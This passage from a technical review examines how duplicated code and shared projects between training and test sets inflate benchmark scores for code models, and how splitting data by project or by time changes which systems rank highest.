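Restricting the pool by project removes near-duplicates along with everything else the project's commits have in common. Allamanis tested the effect of near-duplicates alone. He trained each model once, on data that still contained duplicates, as most earlier researchers had done. He then scored it on the test set with and without the files that had a near-duplicate in the training data. Neither version of the test set repeated a file, so the surplus copies in the duplication formula did not affect the scores.

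For the most detailed experiment, he used a small neural model that predicts the next token in a JavaScript file. It represents each of the last few tokens as a list of 128 numbers, combines the lists, and assigns a probability to each of the 10,000 most common tokens. Any token outside that vocabulary counts as an error. The scores are averages over five random splits.

| Measure | With cross-set duplicates | Without | Change |
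|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all tokens | 55.1% | 49.1% | −10.9% |
| Accuracy, identifiers only | 17.7% | 8.6% | −51.4% |
| Perplexity, all tokens (lower is better) | 7.5 | 9.4 | +25.3% |
| Perplexity, identifiers only | 55.4 | 76.1 | +37.4% |

The duplicates added six points to overall accuracy and doubled the accuracy on identifiers. Closing brackets and keywords are fairly predictable in any file, but rare names become easier to predict when duplicates repeat them in the same surrounding code. The neural model therefore gains most from overlap on identifiers, which are also where a copying method has its advantage.

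The published averages don't show the network's accuracy on duplicated files separately. If those files contained between a fifth and a quarter of the test tokens, the network's identifier accuracy on them would have to be between 45% and 54% to raise the average from 8.6% to 17.7%. The assumed share is roughly in line with the 24% of files that Allamanis expected to have a duplicate in training. The estimate is rough because files vary in length.

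Allamanis also retrained the network after removing duplicates from the training set. Its accuracy on the duplicate-free test set was 49.2% overall and 8.3% on identifiers, almost the same as before retraining. The duplicates had therefore inflated the network's measured accuracy while doing little harm to the network itself.

He then applied the method to existing systems for other tasks. Code2vec is a neural model that names methods. JsNice, which predicts variable names, and PHOG, which completes code, are non-neural statistical models. The last system in the table is a translation network that writes Python documentation.

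| System and measure | With cross-set duplicates | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2vec, F1 on method names | 50.98 | 44.71 | −12.3% |
| JsNice, accuracy on variable names | 55.04 | 34.44 | −37.4% |
| PHOG, accuracy on syntax-tree types | 75.69 | 71.80 | −5.1% |
| PHOG, accuracy on identifiers | 61.43 | 48.94 | −20.3% |
| PHOG, accuracy on text strings | 43.89 | 25.62 | −41.6% |
| Translation network, BLEU on documentation | 13.86 | 12.32 | −11.1% |

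PHOG and JsNice used the same JavaScript collection, yet the losses range from 5% to 42%. The share of duplicated files is therefore a poor guide to how much a score is inflated. The inflation depends on the model and on what it has to predict. PHOG loses little when predicting the type of the next program element, which follows from the language's grammar, but a lot when predicting text strings, which can contain anything.

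Duplicated files hardly mattered for one task, which Allamanis considered but left out. In this task, a program picks the right variable for a gap in C# code. Surplus copies make up 10.6% of the files in the dataset, but only 0.5% of the gaps were duplicated, because most of the copied files were partly generated by software and offered few variables to choose from.

Results for JsNice show why it's better to keep the trained model fixed. When Allamanis also removed duplicates from its training set, its accuracy on the duplicate-free test set fell from 34.44% to 29.41%. He suggests that the smaller training set reduced accuracy more than the duplicates had. Comparing 55.04% with 29.41% would therefore measure the combined effect of overlap and lost training data.

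### Bigger networks gain more

Allamanis repeated the next-token experiment with networks of different sizes, which he varied by changing the number of values that represent each token. As the networks grew, the gap between the two test scores widened for identifiers and for all tokens. He attributes this to memorisation, since a larger network has more room to store duplicated code.

A comparison on duplicated data can therefore favour the larger of two networks even if it is no better on new code. Schall and Czinczoll similarly say that biases in older commit datasets let inferior models get higher scores.

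A nearest-neighbour baseline stores every training example in full, so it should gain at least as much from exact duplicates as any network, if it finds them. But Allamanis did not run such a baseline in these experiments, and his result on network size supports the earlier point that the baseline's advantage on overlapping examples shrinks as networks memorise more.

### Adding duplicates in known amounts

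Shi and colleagues controlled the amount of overlap in TL-CodeSum, the collection of Java methods that mixes projects across the training and test sets. They removed duplicated examples from the test set, which shrank it from 8,714 methods to 6,449, and left the 69,708 training methods unchanged. They then added random training examples to the cleaned test set in increasing amounts and scored five comment generators at each duplication ratio.

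The five systems were:

- CodeNN, an early neural model that reads code as a sequence of words
- Deepcom, which reads only the syntax tree, flattened into a sequence
- Astattgru, which reads both the code and the tree
- NCS, a Transformer that can also copy words from the code
- Rencos, the hybrid of retrieval and generation

All five curves rise with the share of duplicates. A steeper curve means the model depends more on having the answer in its training data. Shi and colleagues single out Rencos for its large rise, which they attribute to its retrieval step finding the test example itself in the training set.

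The ranking also changed with the proportion of duplicates. CodeNN beat Astattgru when there were none, but was no better at any of the other ratios. The result of comparing these two neural models therefore depends on how carefully the test set was cleaned.

Shi and colleagues also scored the five systems before and after removing the naturally occurring duplicates from TL-CodeSum. These scores are in BLEU-CN, which smooths the precisions the same way as B-Norm. They also give scores in BLEU-DC, their preferred variant, but a bug in the software version used for those scores inflated them. The removed examples were 26% of the test set, so the earlier weighted-average formula gives each system's score on them. For CodeNN, it is (33.07 − 0.74 × 15.64) / 0.26, or about 83.

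| System | With duplicates | Without | Implied score on removed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNN | 33.07 | 15.64 | 83 |
| Deepcom | 21.18 | 11.26 | 49 |
| Astattgru | 31.98 | 13.35 | 85 |
| NCS | 45.19 | 27.99 | 94 |
| Rencos | 46.75 | 29.81 | 95 |

Four of the five systems reproduced the comments on duplicated code almost perfectly or fairly closely. CodeNN and Astattgru got more than half their scores from about a quarter of the test set.

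Here Rencos gains no special advantage from duplicates. Removing them lowered its score by 16.9 points and lowered that of NCS, which retrieves nothing, by 17.2. This seems at odds with the steep curve for Rencos in the other experiment, but the kind of duplicate may explain the difference. Code that occurs naturally in both the training and test sets tends to be popular, so it may occur several times in training, and a network that sees it repeatedly can memorise it. A randomly chosen training example will often occur only once, which is enough for retrieval but may not be enough for the network.

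These figures also show why a nearest-neighbour baseline might beat one network and lose to another on the same data. Suppose the baseline scores 100 on the duplicated examples and trails every network by 6 points on the rest. Deepcom scores only 49 on the duplicates, so by the tie-point formula the baseline would overtake it once about 11% of the test examples were duplicates. It would need about 50% to overtake NCS. On TL-CodeSum, where 26% are duplicates, the baseline would score above Deepcom and below NCS. Exact duplicates can therefore easily explain why copying beats a network that memorises badly, but less easily why it beats one that memorises well.

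Rencos kept its small lead over NCS after the duplicates were removed. The cleaned TL-CodeSum dataset still has methods from the same projects in its training and test sets, and those methods may be worth retrieving even when they aren't copies.

### Duplicates, shared projects and cause

The restricted pools give the clearest evidence of a causal effect on copying. Etemadi and Monperrus kept the method and the test commits the same and changed only the pool NNGen could copy from, so that change must have caused the drop from 17.06 to 2.68. However, removing a project removed both its near-identical commits and its names and habitual phrases. Measuring how much each contributed would require the two-step removal described earlier.

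Allamanis isolated near-duplicates, but his two test sets contain different files. He reports that many of the JavaScript duplicates are configuration-like files that differ mostly in their settings. Such files might be easy to predict even for a network that had never seen a copy. If so, part of the drop in accuracy comes from removing easy files from the test. The wider gap for larger networks suggests that memorisation also contributes, but not how much. A better check would keep the same test files and delete their copies from the training set.

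The added training examples in Shi and colleagues' experiment largely avoid this problem, since they were drawn at random and not because other projects had copied them. But each appears in the training data word for word, with its answer. The curves therefore show the gain from perfect overlap, which is larger than a program can expect from pairs like `test24` and `test25` in the OpenDDAL project.

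Shi and colleagues also tested this looser kind of overlap by splitting CodeSearchNet, whose creators had already removed duplicates, in three ways with training sets of nearly equal size. In the first split, methods from the same class could appear in both the training and test sets. In the second, each class stayed in one set, but its project could appear in both. In the third and strictest, each project stayed in one set.

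| System | Classes and projects mixed | Classes kept whole | Projects kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCS | 30.12 | 23.25 | 11.80 |
| Rencos | 25.03 | 19.75 | 11.19 |

NCS, the pure neural model, lost 18 points between the loosest and the strictest version, and Rencos, the hybrid, lost 14. Related code evidently helps a lot even without duplicates, and neighbouring classes matter as well as neighbouring methods. The test methods also change from one version to the next, so some of the difference could come from harder projects. NCS lost more than Rencos, so sharing projects between training and test data doesn't always favour retrieval.

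Adding training data can also increase the overlap. On a random split of Funcom, Shi and colleagues enlarged the training set from 69,708 methods to 1.9 million and kept the test set the same. NCS's score rose from 27.89 to 40.73 and Rencos's from 24.02 to 33.95. With more methods drawn from the same projects, a test method is more likely to have a close match in the training set, so these gains combine the effect of more data with the effect of greater similarity between training and test data.

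None of these experiments changed the overlap for both a pure nearest-neighbour baseline and a neural model on the same data. Etemadi and Monperrus tested only copying, Allamanis tested only trained models, and the retrieval system in Shi and colleagues' study also generates text. The experiments explain why overlap raises scores, but they don't directly show that it changes which of the two methods scores higher.

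## What changes when data are split by project or by time

Splitting the same examples differently changes the overlap for every method, so copying and neural models can be compared directly. All the scores may fall because unfamiliar projects are harder, or the ranking may change. By the earlier formula, the ranking changes only if the share of overlapping examples crosses the point where the two methods tie, so a large fall in scores is not evidence that copying has lost its advantage.

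### One model on twelve splits

LeClair and McMillan measured the drop in performance for one neural comment-generation model. They randomly split the 2.1 million Java methods in Funcom four times by method and four times by project, and each time trained the same encoder-decoder network on about 1.94 million methods. They made another four splits by project without first removing auto-generated methods.

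| Split | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Mean BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By method (random) | 20.97 | 23.74 | 23.67 | 23.68 | 23.02 |
| By project | 17.81 | 16.73 | 17.11 | 17.99 | 17.41 |
| By project, generated code kept | 19.11 | 19.09 | 18.04 | 15.66 | 17.98 |

The random split raised the average by 5.6 points, or nearly a third. A lucky draw can't explain this, because the lowest score with a split by method is three points above the highest score with a split by project in the second row. The training sets were also almost equal in size. LeClair and McMillan call the increase false because it comes from putting methods from the test projects into the training set.

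The evidence on generated code is weaker. Keeping generated code raised the average by only half a point, while the gap between the best and worst draws grew from 1.3 points to 3.5. LeClair and McMillan point out that some projects contain much more generated code than others, so the result depends on which side of the split those projects are assigned to.

With only one model, the experiment can't show whether the ranking of methods changes.

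### NNGen falls from first place to fourth

Tao and colleagues did compare several systems. After the random split on which NNGen came first, they divided the same commits in two other ways. For the split by time, they trained on the oldest 80% of each language's commits and tested on the newest 10%. For the split by project, they divided each language's 100 projects in the same proportions. These are the average B-Norm scores over the five programming languages, with each system's rank:

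| System | Random | By time | By project |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGen | 17.82 (1st) | 9.86 (3rd) | 5.97 (4th) |
| PtrGNCMsg | 16.74 (2nd) | 12.98 (1st) | 8.61 (1st) |
| NMT | 14.18 (3rd) | 8.41 (4th) | 6.46 (3rd) |
| Jiang's model | 14.12 (4th) | 6.82 (5th) | 5.83 (5th) |
| CoDiSum | 13.01 (5th) | 10.69 (2nd) | 7.76 (2nd) |

NMT is the network from Tao and colleagues' single-project tests. Their table gives CoDiSum's average when data are split by time as 11.17, but that figure repeats its JavaScript score. Its scores for the five languages average 10.69, which also fits the 17.88% drop they report. CoDiSum ranks second with either average.

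Every system did worse on both of the new splits, and NNGen lost the most points on each. NNGen lost 8.0 points on the split by time and 11.9 on the split by project, while PtrGNCMsg lost 3.8 and 8.1. Neural models can depend on familiar data too, as copying does. On the split by time, Jiang's neural model lost 52% of its random-split score, compared with 45% for NNGen.

A rank correlation measures the reordering separately from the loss. If d is the change in a system's rank and n is the number of systems, Spearman's rank correlation is

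ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Between the random split and the split by time, the five ranks change by 2, 1, 1, 1 and 3, so the sum of the squared changes, Σd², is 16 and ρ is 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. Between the random split and the split by project, Σd² is 20 and ρ is 0. The random-split ranking is therefore almost useless for predicting the other two. The rankings by time and by project differ only in the order of NNGen and NMT, which gives a ρ of 0.9.

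Five systems are too few for a precise estimate, but the same pattern appears in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), which compares 112 configurations of a model for sensor data. The random-split ranking correlated at 0.33 with the ranking on new devices and at 0.30 with the ranking on new people, while those two rankings correlated at 0.89 with each other. Rankings of recommender systems also change with the split, according to *Time to Split* (2025), although they stayed stable on two of its datasets.

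### Exceptions by language

The averages hide some disagreement between programming languages. These are the systems with the highest score in each:

| Language | Random | By time | By project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | NNGen (17.81) | PtrGNCMsg (13.30) | CoDiSum (10.23) |
| C# | NNGen (22.92) | PtrGNCMsg (9.38) | NNGen (9.89) |
| C++ | NNGen (13.69) | CoDiSum (12.24) | PtrGNCMsg (6.28) |
| Python | NNGen (16.64) | PtrGNCMsg (13.21) | CoDiSum (9.23) |
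| JavaScript | PtrGNCMsg (19.58) | PtrGNCMsg (18.07) | PtrGNCMsg (11.98) |

Tao and colleagues print PtrGNCMsg's scores in bold for C++ split by time and for Java and Python split by project, but CoDiSum scores higher in all three. PtrGNCMsg is third for Java split by project, just behind NMT, though it is still the best system on average.

C# is an exception, because NNGen's copying leads there even when the test projects are new. Without C#, NNGen's average on the split by project drops to 4.99 and it ranks last, behind Jiang's model at 6.08. C# also differed from the other languages in the single-project tests. Code copied between C# projects could help NNGen, but one or two unusual projects could also explain the result, since there are only about ten test projects per language.

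PtrGNCMsg and CoDiSum, the two systems that overtook NNGen on both new splits, can copy words from the new diff into the message, whereas NNGen can only copy an old message. If a developer in an unseen project fixes a class called `RouteCache`, the name is in the diff but probably in no training message. CoDiSum also replaces identifiers with placeholders, as Liu, Gao and colleagues (2019) explain in *ATOM*, which should make it less dependent on names from the training projects. Tao and colleagues also credit PtrGNCMsg's copying mechanism for its results on later commits. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the systems differ in other ways too.

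None of the five systems does well on new projects, including PtrGNCMsg, which ranks first. Under B-Norm, a five-word message that shares one word with a five-word reference scores 24. A system would average 6 if a quarter of its messages matched the developer's to this extent and the rest had no words in common.

### The same test methods after different training

Tao and colleagues tested on different commits in each split, so their project-split test set may simply contain harder projects. Nie and colleagues removed this problem by training a model in different ways and testing it on the same examples. They collected 77,475 Java methods with comments from 160 projects and proceeded as follows:

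1. They sorted the methods by date. In the split by time, methods from before 2019 are for training, those from 2019 for validation and those from 2020 for testing.
2. They divided each project's methods at random, 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.
3. They divided the projects themselves in the same proportions.
4. They assembled a training set and a test set for each kind of split.
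5. For each pair of splits, they kept the examples that belong to both test sets as a common test set.
6. They cut all the training sets to the same size, 50,879 methods.

Suppose a project called Harbour is a test project in the split by project. A random fifth of its methods is also in the test set of the random split, and these methods go into the common test set. The model trained on the random split may train on Harbour's other methods, while the model trained on the split by project sees none of them. Both are then tested on the same methods. Nie and colleagues used a separate common test set for each pair of splits because too few examples were in the test sets of all three splits.

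The study compared two neural models that predict method names. Code2Vec picks a whole name from those in its training set, while Code2Seq builds a name word by word. Code2Vec chooses with learned weights, so it isn't a nearest-neighbour baseline, but like one, it can't produce a name that is absent from the training data.

The table gives F1. Scores are comparable only within a common test set.

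| Common test set | Training split | Code2Vec | Code2Seq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and by project (3,344 methods) | Random | 57.9 | 46.5 |
| | By project | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| Random and by time (2,011 methods) | Random | 63.7 | 46.9 |
| | By time | 56.2 | 42.9 |
| By project and by time (2,211 methods) | By project | 13.0 | 28.8 |
| | By time | 53.9 | 40.6 |

On the same 3,344 test methods, Code2Vec scored 11 points higher than Code2Seq after training on a random split, but 16 points lower after training on other projects. Code2Vec's score fell by 41 points, three times as much as Code2Seq's. The training sets were also the same size, so neither harder test methods nor less training data can explain the drop.

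Code2Vec led again after training on the split by time. Its training data were at least a year older than the test methods but came from the same projects. For this pair of models, which one led therefore depended on whether the training data included code from the test projects, not on how recent that code was.

The reversal is clear for F1 but not for exact match. After training on other projects, Code2Vec got 6.5% of the names completely right and Code2Seq got 7.6%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. After training on the random split, Code2Vec got 42.7% and Code2Seq got 17.6%. Code2Seq's advantage on new projects comes mostly from getting parts of names right.

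### Shared names without shared code

Exact duplicates can't have caused the reversal. Nie and colleagues had already deleted test examples that also occur in the training data. They also repeated the evaluation after removing test methods whose code was identical to a training method's, even if the names differed. This removed 19% of the test methods for the naming task. Code2Vec still led by 51.7 to 44.0 after training on the random split and by 46.8 to 37.0 after training on the split by time. After training on other projects, it still trailed by 12.4 to 28.2 on the last common test set. The vocabulary shared by methods within a project is enough to change the ranking.

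Another of their filters shows which part of that vocabulary matters. They removed every test method whose name already occurs in the training data, which was 72.5% of them. Several classes in a project may each have a method called `encodePayload`, for example, with different code in each. Without such repeated names, Code2Seq led after every kind of training:

| Training split | Code2Vec | Code2Seq |
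|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.1 | 39.9 |
| By project | 12.9 | 31.9 |
| By time | 14.3 | 30.3 |

Nie and colleagues write that their findings still hold after this filtering. Scores do still fall, but the ranking no longer changes. Code2Vec's lead came from names that it could reproduce whole.

Training on code from the same project helps a model predict even names that did not appear in training. On this filtered test set, Code2Seq scored 39.9 after training on the random split and 31.9 after training on other projects. The model can learn words and habits from a project's code and recombine them in a new name.

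Nie and colleagues compared three models for comment generation: a Transformer, a simpler network called Seq2Seq, and DeepComHybrid, which reads both the code and its syntax tree. Scores fell by a large amount when the split changed, but the models' ranking did not reverse.

| Training split | DeepComHybrid | Seq2Seq | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.0 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| By project | 11.4 | 13.7 | 14.1 |

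All three models write comments word by word, so none depends on answers from the training data the way Code2Vec does. Their ranking stays the same, but the Transformer's lead over Seq2Seq shrinks from 4.3 BLEU points to 0.4, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

### Falling scores with a stable ranking

*ATOM* is the clearest case in which commit message systems kept their order. Liu, Gao and colleagues named the paper after their hybrid system, which writes one message from the syntax trees of the changed code, retrieves another from the training set, and uses a small network to choose between them. On a random split, it chose the retrieved message 56% of the time. They collected about 160,000 commits from 56 Java projects, after removing duplicates, and compared ATOM with NNGen and with NMT, the network that Tao and colleagues also tested. These are the BLEU scores:

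| System | Random | By time | By project |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 10.51 | 3.53 | 0.82 |
| NNGen | 8.04 | 2.49 | 0.15 |
| NMT | 5.23 | 1.47 | 0.00 |

ATOM leads throughout, and NNGen stays ahead of NMT. Tao and colleagues also found NNGen ahead of NMT on the split by time, but on the split by project they found NMT ahead, including on Java projects. The scores in the last column of the *ATOM* table are so close to zero that their order means little. If only single-word matches count, the three systems are within one point of each other.

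The *ATOM* comparison across splits also leaves out PtrGNCMsg and CoDiSum, the systems most likely to overtake NNGen. Liu, Gao and colleagues ran them only on the random split, where the models scored just 0.45 and 1.75. The BLEU variant may partly explain these low scores, since CoDiSum scored 2.00 under unsmoothed B-Moses and 14.00 under B-Norm on Tao and colleagues' Java data. So the stable order in *ATOM* doesn't contradict the finding that a stronger neural model can overtake copying on new data.

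Liu, Gao and colleagues concluded from the collapse that splitting by project may be unsuitable for commit messages, and that a random split is the best practice. They gave three reasons. Neural models need to learn about a project before they can describe its changes. Functions such as getters and setters occur in many projects, whereas a change to one project may have no counterpart elsewhere. They had also deleted bot messages and other stock messages, which are the most likely to recur across projects.

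These reasons explain why the task is hard, but a hard test can still be valid. If a system has learned nothing that transfers to a new project, it should score near zero. The contrast with comments is also less sharp than they suggest, because the Transformer in Nie and colleagues' study lost three quarters of its BLEU score on new projects. The objection does hold for ranking, since we can't distinguish good systems from bad ones when they all score close to zero. That is a reason to use a more sensitive score or an easier set of commits, but not to go back to a random split, which measures something else.

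Performance drops much less on some tasks. *Deep Learning-Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (2025) reports that systems for checking whether a method's name fits its code perform only slightly differently on new projects, perhaps because they only have to recognise a bad name, not reproduce the project's own words. *DARE* (2026) describes a model that searches for functions in the statistical language R. Its score for ranking the right function near the top was 93.92 when training and test queries could concern the same functions. The score fell to 85.08 when the test functions were new to training and to 85.75 when whole packages were. The right function was always among the candidates, so the model never had to generate an unfamiliar name.

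Small reversals also occur between neural models. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) presents a benchmark for checking bioinformatics papers against their code. All models did much worse across projects than within them. UniXcoder was the best model within projects, but CodeBERT was slightly ahead of it across projects on two measures. Both are pretrained on code and neither copies an answer from a training example, so a change in ranking does not prove that the system that fell behind was copying.

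### How long a line of code survives

A benchmark can leak information even if a model sees nothing from the future. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) followed 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript repositories and trained models to predict how soon each line would disappear. The models used only what was known when a developer added the line, such as its text, file, author and commit.

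Gurov scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of lines that a model puts in the right order of lifetime. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For lines that developers removed with their file or in a large deletion, the same model got these scores on lines from the same half-year:

| How Gurov separated training and test lines | Concordance |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
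| By the commit that added them | about 0.75 |
| By directory | about 0.75 |
| By time | 0.72 |

Suppose a developer adds a feature in one commit that touches six files, and the team removes the feature a year later. A split by file can put three of those files in the training set and three in the test set. The model can then learn from the training files that lines from that commit are deleted early, and predict the same for the test files, even if the two sets share no copied text.

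Gurov first attributed the effect to lines being removed together, and later to their being added together. Concordance fell only to 0.77 when he kept lines removed together on the same side of the split, and to about 0.75 when he kept lines from the same original commit together. The two groupings are hard to tell apart because two thirds of the lines that were added together and later removed were also removed together. Either way, code benchmarks that randomly assign individual functions to training or test can split up functions that a developer wrote in one sitting.

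The concordance of 0.72 also depends on the cutoff date. Gurov repeated the split by time at five cutoffs between July 2022 and July 2024, each time training on older lines and testing on those from the next six months. Concordance for removals ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects were deleting code. A single cutoff could have made the model look fairly useful or only slightly better than chance. He recommends splitting by time, measuring predictions within projects, using several cutoffs and reporting the spread.

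Tao and colleagues, Nie and colleagues, and Liu, Gao and colleagues each used only one time-based split, so systems with similar scores could rank differently if the data were split at another date. Splitting by project has the same weakness when researchers draw only one split. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) measured how often a limited test recovers the ranking from a much larger one. In an experiment on text data, a single split recovered that ranking in 24% of runs, while averaging over 20 splits recovered it in 56%.

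Random splits remain in use in 2026. *Cross-Project Bug Localization* (2026), which tests models that find the files responsible for a reported bug, lists its random split as a threat to its results. With such a split, the training data can include bugs reported after a test bug in the same file, and so reveal a fix that had not been made when the test bug was reported. The paper recommends a test in date order but does not run one.

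### Other reasons for the falls

Scores on a split by project depend partly on how hard the chosen test projects are. Gros and colleagues' retrieval scores varied so widely between project splits of one dataset that the score from a single split may reflect the chosen projects more than the method. LeClair and McMillan reduced this risk by averaging results from four splits, and Nie and colleagues avoided it by using common test sets. Scores still fell sharply in both studies, so the choice of test projects can't be the only cause. That choice may, however, explain the exact ranks in Tao and colleagues' project-split results.

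A smaller retrieval pool is a less convincing explanation. Nie and colleagues made their training sets equal in size, and LeClair and McMillan's were nearly equal. A larger pool also didn't help NNGen when Etemadi and Monperrus filled it with commits from other projects. Splitting by project instead reduces the supply of relevant examples.

Drift over time is harder to rule out. Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest that a team may work on one feature for months and then move to another, and that the people writing the messages may change too. They trained on the oldest 90% of each project's commits, so every test project also appeared in training, but all three systems still lost about two thirds or more of their scores. Tao and colleagues applied one cutoff date to all projects in a language. A project that started late could therefore have few or no commits in training, which makes their split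 by time partly a split by project.

Splits by time also remove some examples that a working tool could use. Suppose training stops in March and the test includes a Kettle commit from December. A random split might leave commits made the week after it in the pool, though a tool couldn't have them in practice. A split by time removes those commits, along with everything the team committed between March and December. NNGen could add the commits from those months to its pool without any training. Part of its fall from 17.82 to 9.86 may come from freezing the pool, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

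Repeated answers can still help retrieval when data are split by time, because developers copy older code into newer files and the older version stays in the training data, where a program can find it. To limit this, Nie and colleagues collected each project's code at three dates and kept only the earliest copy of any method that was unchanged from one date to the next. Otherwise a method from 2018 could have reappeared as a new test example in 2020.

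Even so, much of the Transformer's apparent success on later code came from comments that were already in the training data. Trained on the split by time, it scored 56.3 BLEU on the test set that this split shares with the random one, but 19.8 without the test comments that also occur word for word in the training data. The removed comments may have been easier anyway, but a split by time doesn't stop a model from scoring well by repeating comments it was trained on.

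Splitting data by project or date can still leave the same answers in both the training and test sets. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) tested agents that convert code for Oracle databases into code for PostgreSQL, another database system. They matched 1,833 pairs of examples from the two systems' documentation, but these had only 664 different PostgreSQL answers, so 72% of the test examples had the same reference answer as a training example, even though the Oracle code was different.

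In tests by Grynets and colleagues, copying the answer of the most similar training example scored 0.222 for agreement with the reference, while the best system built on a large language model scored 0.163. When they then kept all pairs with the same answer on one side of the split, the score from copying fell to 0.119. That drop alone doesn't show that the language model would score higher than copying on the new split. A correct conversion of the Oracle code could also score low, because the references are documentation examples on related topics, not translations of that code.

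## When training on the same project is a fair test

LeClair and McMillan recommend keeping all information from test projects out of the training data, because it would inflate the score. Others object that a developer's tool can normally read the project it works on. A test that hides the project's history therefore underrates any method that would use that history, including retrieval.

Commit messages are a good case for this objection. *From Commit Message Generation to History-Aware Commit Message Completion* (Eliseeva, Golubev and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a message that begins with "fix(docs):", a format that a model can pick up from the developer's earlier messages but not from the diff. Adding those messages to the input raised the B-Norm score from 15.3 to 16.9. Eliseeva and colleagues had to build a new dataset to test this, because filtering, random splits and random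 sampling had broken up the commit history in most earlier ones. Liu, Gao and colleagues went further and rejected splitting commit data by project altogether.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reports of leakage and related errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. They count a dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim is about data with the same dependence. By this rule, a same-project score can be fair evidence that NNGen works on projects whose history it can search, but can overstate how well it works on projects in general.

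### Three uses and the split each needs

Nie and colleagues argue that researchers should decide how developers will use a model, then choose a data split that matches that use. They illustrate three uses with an imaginary developer, Alice.

Suppose a developer has written comments for some of the methods in a project and wants a model to write the rest. She trains it on the commented methods, plus examples from other projects because her own are few. Some of the uncommented methods may be older than the ones she trains on, but that isn't leakage, since all the code exists when she runs the tool. A random split suits this use. Nie and colleagues still find it somewhat unrealistic, because it can use late code from project A to predict early code in project B while also using late code from B to predict early code in A. It also hides comments at random, whereas developers probably leave certain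 kinds of methods undocumented, such as small internal helpers.

If a developer has written no comments in her project, she can train only on other projects, and a split by project is the right test. Nie and colleagues call the absence of comments a strong assumption. It also stops being true once she accepts some generated comments, because she can use those to train the next model.

In the remaining use, a model trained on past code helps with new code. Alice writes each comment at about the same time as its method, and her editor suggests the wording. The editor's model was trained on everything available up to some date, including her own project, and she uses it until she downloads a newer one. Testing this use requires splitting the data by time, so that the training code is older than the test code. Nie and colleagues leave open how often to retrain the model.

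### Whether the tool will meet duplicates

Even when a tool will have access to the project's history, evaluators still have to decide how to handle duplicates. Allamanis proposes basing that decision on the data the tool will have to work on. A developer who reuses a file pastes it in whole, so a code completion tool never has to predict it token by token, and duplicates don't belong in a test of code completion.

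A fair test can include duplicated code when the tool's job is to recover meaningful names in code where someone has replaced them with meaningless ones. Such code often includes copied libraries, and recognising them is part of the job. JsNice, one such tool, did much worse at predicting variable names once Allamanis removed duplicated files from the test. For someone who wants to read code full of bundled libraries, the higher score from before the duplicates were removed could be the better guide, if the test contains about as much copied code as theirs does.

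The same question helps with commit messages. Liu and colleagues had good reason to delete messages written by bots, because nobody needs a tool to generate those. But a developer who releases a new version every month makes nearly the same change each time and needs a message for each one, so those near-duplicates belong in a test of a tool for that developer.

### The revision rule

LeClair and McMillan advise against training and testing on the same project, but they make an exception for tools that write comments inside a code editor. Such a tool has the programmer's source code and edit history, and they expect it to benefit from examples in the same project. They require the training data to predate the request. If a programmer asks for comments at revision 75 and later takes the project to revision 100, an experiment that simulates this request may train only on revisions 1 to 74,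 because the later ones did not exist yet.

It's easy to break the rule by accident. Many code completion benchmarks delete one function from a finished project and test whether a model can rewrite it, but the other files still contain traces of the function. Ma, Koul and colleagues (2025) give an example in *SpecAgent* where the benchmark deletes a function called `save`, but another file still calls `save(y)` and then prints "saved". They ran the same retrieval agent on projects with such traces and on versions from which another agent had removed them. With the retrieval agent's help, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote 34.3% of the functions correctly with the traces present and 28.0% without them. The cleaned versions are artificial, so the gap in real projects could be different.

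For each of 400 functions in *HumanEvo*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored the project to its state just before a developer added the function. They then compared retrieval from that version with retrieval from the latest one.

| GPT-4 with retrieval | Latest version | Restored version |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions correct | 34.5% | 26.5% |
| Java functions correct | 20.5% | 14.5% |

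All seven models tested did worse on the restored versions, with scores falling by 10% to 61% depending on the model, the language and how context was chosen. The models are old, but the comparison is still informative about benchmarks. The latest version can also lack useful code that developers have since deleted. GPT-4 solved 16 Java tasks only with the latest version and 4 only with the restored one, so the benefit of seeing later code outweighed the loss of deleted code.

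### Local data with the dates in order

Tao and colleagues' single-project tests suggested that a model learns more from a project's own commits than from those of other projects. Several later studies also trained only on examples older than the test examples.

Ahmed and Devanbu (2022), in *Learning code summarization from a small and local dataset*, first checked whether older code in a project contains the names a model will need later. In five Java projects, they compared the names in the first 100 functions with those in the next 100. The Jaccard similarity was between 0.10 and 0.19 within a project and at most 0.08 between projects.

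They then tested comment generation on 34 Java and Python projects. They sorted each project's functions by creation date, trained on the oldest 80% and divided the rest between validation and testing. They compared four pretrained models after fine-tuning (further training for a specific task) on other projects and on the test project itself. PolyGlot, which had already trained on more than 900,000 examples from other projects, received the local examples as an addition. For the other models, the local examples replaced those from other projects. These are the average BLEU scores on Java:

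| Model | Over 150 local examples: other projects → own project | 100–150 local examples: other projects → own project |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 18.65 → 12.76 | 17.72 → 11.56 |
| GCBhybrid | 18.83 → 22.71 | 17.84 → 21.34 |
| CodeT5 | 19.52 → 22.69 | 19.18 → 5.33 |
| PolyGlot | 19.72 → 25.87 | 18.93 → 23.39 |

Training data from the same project helped only models that could learn from a few hundred examples. GraphCodeBERT has no pretrained component for writing text, and a few hundred examples were too few to train one. GCBhybrid adds a pretrained one and did much better. CodeT5 improved with more than 150 examples but performed very poorly with fewer.

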